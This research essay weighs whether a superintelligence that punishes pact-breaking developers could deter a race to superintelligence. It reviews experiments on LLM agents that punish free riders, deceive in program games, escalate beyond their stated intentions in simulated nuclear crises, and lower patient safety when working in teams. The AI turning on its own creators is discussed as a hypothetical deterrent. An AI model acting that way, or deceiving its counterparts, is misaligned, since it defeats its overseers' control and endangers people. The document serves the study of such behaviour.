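Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls for broad public agreement that anyone who breaks a pact against building superintelligence should lose more than they gain by it. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this agreement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of treachery and fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who built it, or might punish them. Developers who foresaw this would have less reason to break the pact.

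Unlike most other penalties, this one might hold after a developer has won dominance. The developer can then order its rivals to lift their sanctions, but it might be unable to overrule the superintelligence that gave it dominance. The coalition would also not bear the cost of punishing. The states and companies would still have to agree on the pact's rules, which Manheim considers difficult.

In the earlier calculation, A already had 20, and stood to win 100 if its dash succeeded and lose 50 if it failed. Suppose A believes that a superintelligence might turn on it, so that it would lose 50 even after a successful dash. If nobody else resists and the dash has a 0.9 chance of success, A holds back only if it thinks betrayal is more than 48 percent likely. If its rivals have already cut its chance of success to 0.5, a 7 percent chance of betrayal is enough to deter it. Manheim thinks a friendly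 superintelligence would probably wipe out whatever a defector had gained, and if A believed that, it would hold back even if nobody else resisted. He concludes more cautiously that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally". If A thinks betrayal is unlikely, the agreement matters mainly when other threats have almost deterred A already.

However, A decides how to train the system. A developer willing to break a pact would presumably try to build a superintelligence that obeyed its developer and ignored everyone else's agreements. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for commitments would be untrustworthy, so building one would be disastrous for its makers too. But an AI could be indifferent to public agreements and still follow A's orders. Manheim hopes most developers would not take the risk, but deterrence has to work on the developer most tempted to take it.

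A careful developer might also remove the deterrent. Developers can't fully control a superintelligence that judges and punishes them, and safety training that taught it to accept correction could also teach it not to turn on them. Finally, by the time the superintelligence exists, the pact has already failed, so punishment can't prevent the breach. The superintelligence would punish only if it cared about carrying out such threats for their own sake, or saw later agreements worth protecting.

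## What AI agents do when punishing is costly

Until AI agents can commit in advance to punishing, a coalition that relies on them has to hope they will choose to punish when the time comes. Researchers have tested parts of this choice with games in which agents read one another's programs, threaten nuclear war, share responsibility for a task, or give up some of their own payoff to sanction one another.

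### Paying to sanction free riders

In a public-goods game, each player divides some tokens between itself and a common pool. The experimenter enlarges the pool and shares it equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping its tokens.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15-round games with seven AI agents each. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Each group's pool grew by 60 percent. Members of the group with sanctions then got another 20 tokens to keep or spend. A token spent on punishment took three from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave its target one.

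Punishment took few tokens in this game. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each, which takes 18 tokens from that agent.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
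| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

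Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions, and in one case its output described free-riding as the best way to maximise its own gain. But several reasoning models also used more punishment relative to rewards. A model that contributes little may therefore still punish, although these ratios don't show how often the models punished or rewarded.

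Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the opposite. Restraining a first mover with rewards would be expensive. In the example of developers A to E, an unopposed dash was worth 65 more to A than holding back, so its four rivals would have to pay it about 16 each to hold back, whereas stopping it cost them 3 each.

The results come from only five runs per model, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't agree on a target or track an offender across rounds. Free riding also gained an agent only a few tokens and didn't end the game.

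### Later tests of punishment

Experiments from 2026 give little reason to expect newer agents to punish well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small models that anyone can download. Each game had four players and ten rounds, and most models played the version without punishment 30 times. The effect of adding punishment could be measured for nine models. In four of them, punishment lowered contributions in the final round, by as much as 53 percent of what the agents had received.

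The agents often punished too much, although two models never punished. The typical model spent 2.5 points per agent per round, and each point removed three from its target. At that rate, a group of four would lose 40 points a round, half of its initial 80. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, although falling contributions may also have caused some of the spending. There was also little free riding for punishment to correct, because eight of the eleven models with complete results contributed at least 78 percent by the last round without it.

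*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, with 24 groups of four agents for each combination of settings. Adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any size. The agents also kept contributing in a round they knew was the last. An agent that ignores how close the end is may be easier to hold to an agreement, but it may also fail to see that A's dash is about to end the game.

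*Bias Cascade* (2026) found more encouraging results: agents punished free riders early on, and contributions then stayed higher than in a group without punishment, even though nobody had to punish again. Deterrence should work this way, but the threat here concerned small contributions to a continuing game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Bin Tareaf, and Teo also used models far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

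*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including some from Google's Gemini 3 family. Every model played every other in four games that set individual gain against the good of the group. All the models defected when they played only once. Repeating a game helped them cooperate, but much less when partners changed. The most effective mechanisms were contracts that moved payoffs between players and mediators that could act for any player who delegated its decision.

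None of these games let players punish others at a loss to themselves, and the experimenters guaranteed that every contract would take effect, a guarantee that rivals facing A don't have. The results support using deposits and trusted third parties more than relying on an agent's willingness to retaliate.

### When agents can read one another's programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests whether models can use the transparency that program equilibrium requires. The models read 239 programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time. A developer who read four rivals' programs with that accuracy would judge all four correctly only 60 percent of the time, if the errors were independent.

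In a second experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after seeing the results. Each pairing had ten runs of ten programming rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were also told they could use it. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

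The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round of programming. After that they relied mainly on the opponent's past moves, partly because simple reciprocity works well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But an agent that learns to retaliate only after a defection would respond too late to a dash for a decisive lead that ends the game.

The experiment then simulated a population in which successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their score took over. Because the experiment had only two players and one underlying model, it couldn't test whether an agent would accept a loss to punish another player for harming a third party.

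### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced an intention and independently chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

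Actions matched announcements about 70 percent of the time, but the mismatches weren't all bluffs. Claude often did more than it had announced once a crisis became serious:

| Level of escalation | Claude did what it announced | Claude did less | Claude did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. In one game it announced a sharp escalation on turn 18 but did much less. On the next turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through and expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold.

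A's dash would also give its rivals limited time to act. An agent that has always seemed too cautious to punish might do so when it is about to lose everything. But A would have no reason to expect this given the agent's earlier caution, so the agent might punish A without having deterred it.

Agents that carry out their threats may also fail to deter opponents. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. When Claude played itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, yet they reached nuclear use on turn 4.

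These figures show how threats work after a crisis has begun, but give little indication of how many crises threats would prevent. The instructions also described one leader as tolerant of risk and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Every game had only two sides, so no player could leave the response to an ally.

### Who acts in a team

Some AI teams have the same problem as the rivals in the volunteer's dilemma, even when their members want the same thing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks, using five Claude models. Most combinations of model and team were run about 30 times.

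In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

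Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. It accounted for about 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams on this task, and the changes that helped most gave one agent the job of ensuring safety:

| Change to the ordinary team | Increase in the share of sepsis cases caught |
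|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 13 points, which could be due to chance |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 points |
| Name one agent as safety lead | 26 points |
| Name a lead and write the document | 32 points |
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24 points |

Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. This fits the earlier argument that rivals should agree beforehand on which of them will act. But the safety lead could change anyone's files, shared the team's goal and lost nothing by fixing a problem. That would not be true of a rival that attacked A.

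When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users who wanted different things with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios, and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

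In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could communicate and 7 percent if they couldn't. As Claude Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. In GPT-5.6 Sol teams of the same sizes, it rose from about 3.3 to 4.

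Communication often failed because agents acted before reading their messages. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, one user's special request went to the agent making the final decision in at least 94 percent of completed cases, but that agent had read the request before deciding in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. Blocking the final decision until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of these cases, while rerunning them without this block fixed 46 percent.

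A coalition could adopt the same rule, so that no agent attacks A before reading what the others know. It would also need to check the messages, because Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58 percent of these team runs. In those runs, the users' interests conflicted only mildly, and no agent had to give up anything to stop another.

Agents that share a goal have much less reason to hold back from punishing. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, a group of agents worked together on a security task. If an agent in such a group gives up its own run to help the others, they can still achieve what it wanted. Copies of one model are also likely to reason alike, so each can more easily predict what the others will do. But B and C have different owners, and the resources B uses to stop A may leave it weaker against C. Loyalty within a group could also help A, because its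 own agents might cooperate better than the coalition's.

### The missing experiment

The evidence suggests that some agents will punish when doing so is costly, but not reliably or in sensible amounts. Irrelevant details can also change their behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Coordination improves when one agent has clear responsibility, at least among agents on the same side. None of these experiments combines several rivals, one defector, costly punishment and a prize that ends the game.

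Such an experiment could build five agents on models from different companies, give them the same choices and payoffs as developers A to E, and score each agent separately. Each of A's rivals would decide whether to give up some of its own payoff to lower A's chance of success, and a successful dash would end the game.

In some runs A should decide for itself whether to dash, which would test deterrence. In others the experimenter should make it dash, because successful deterrence would leave no punishment to observe. Several variations would help to explain the results:

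| Variation | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Raise the cost of acting from 3 to 5 | Whether rivals punish when it no longer pays them individually |
| Name one rival to lead the response | Whether clear responsibility helps when acting is costly |
| Let A offer payments to its rivals | Whether the coalition resists bribes |
| Use copies of one model for all the rivals | Whether copies cooperate better than different models |
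| Reorder the options or describe the game differently | Whether the agents respond consistently |
| Let owners cancel the punishment after A defects | Whether an agent's threat survives its owner's second thoughts |

It would take about 80 runs of each kind of agent to reliably distinguish those that act 60 percent of the time from those that act 80 percent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could usually run only five.

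The game should also look unfamiliar. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a well-known bargaining game, only one of the twelve models adjusted fully to the new payoffs, and some of the others may have been repeating results from their training data. Even in an unfamiliar game, the agents would lose only points. Their owners might give them very different instructions if punishing A put real data centres at risk.
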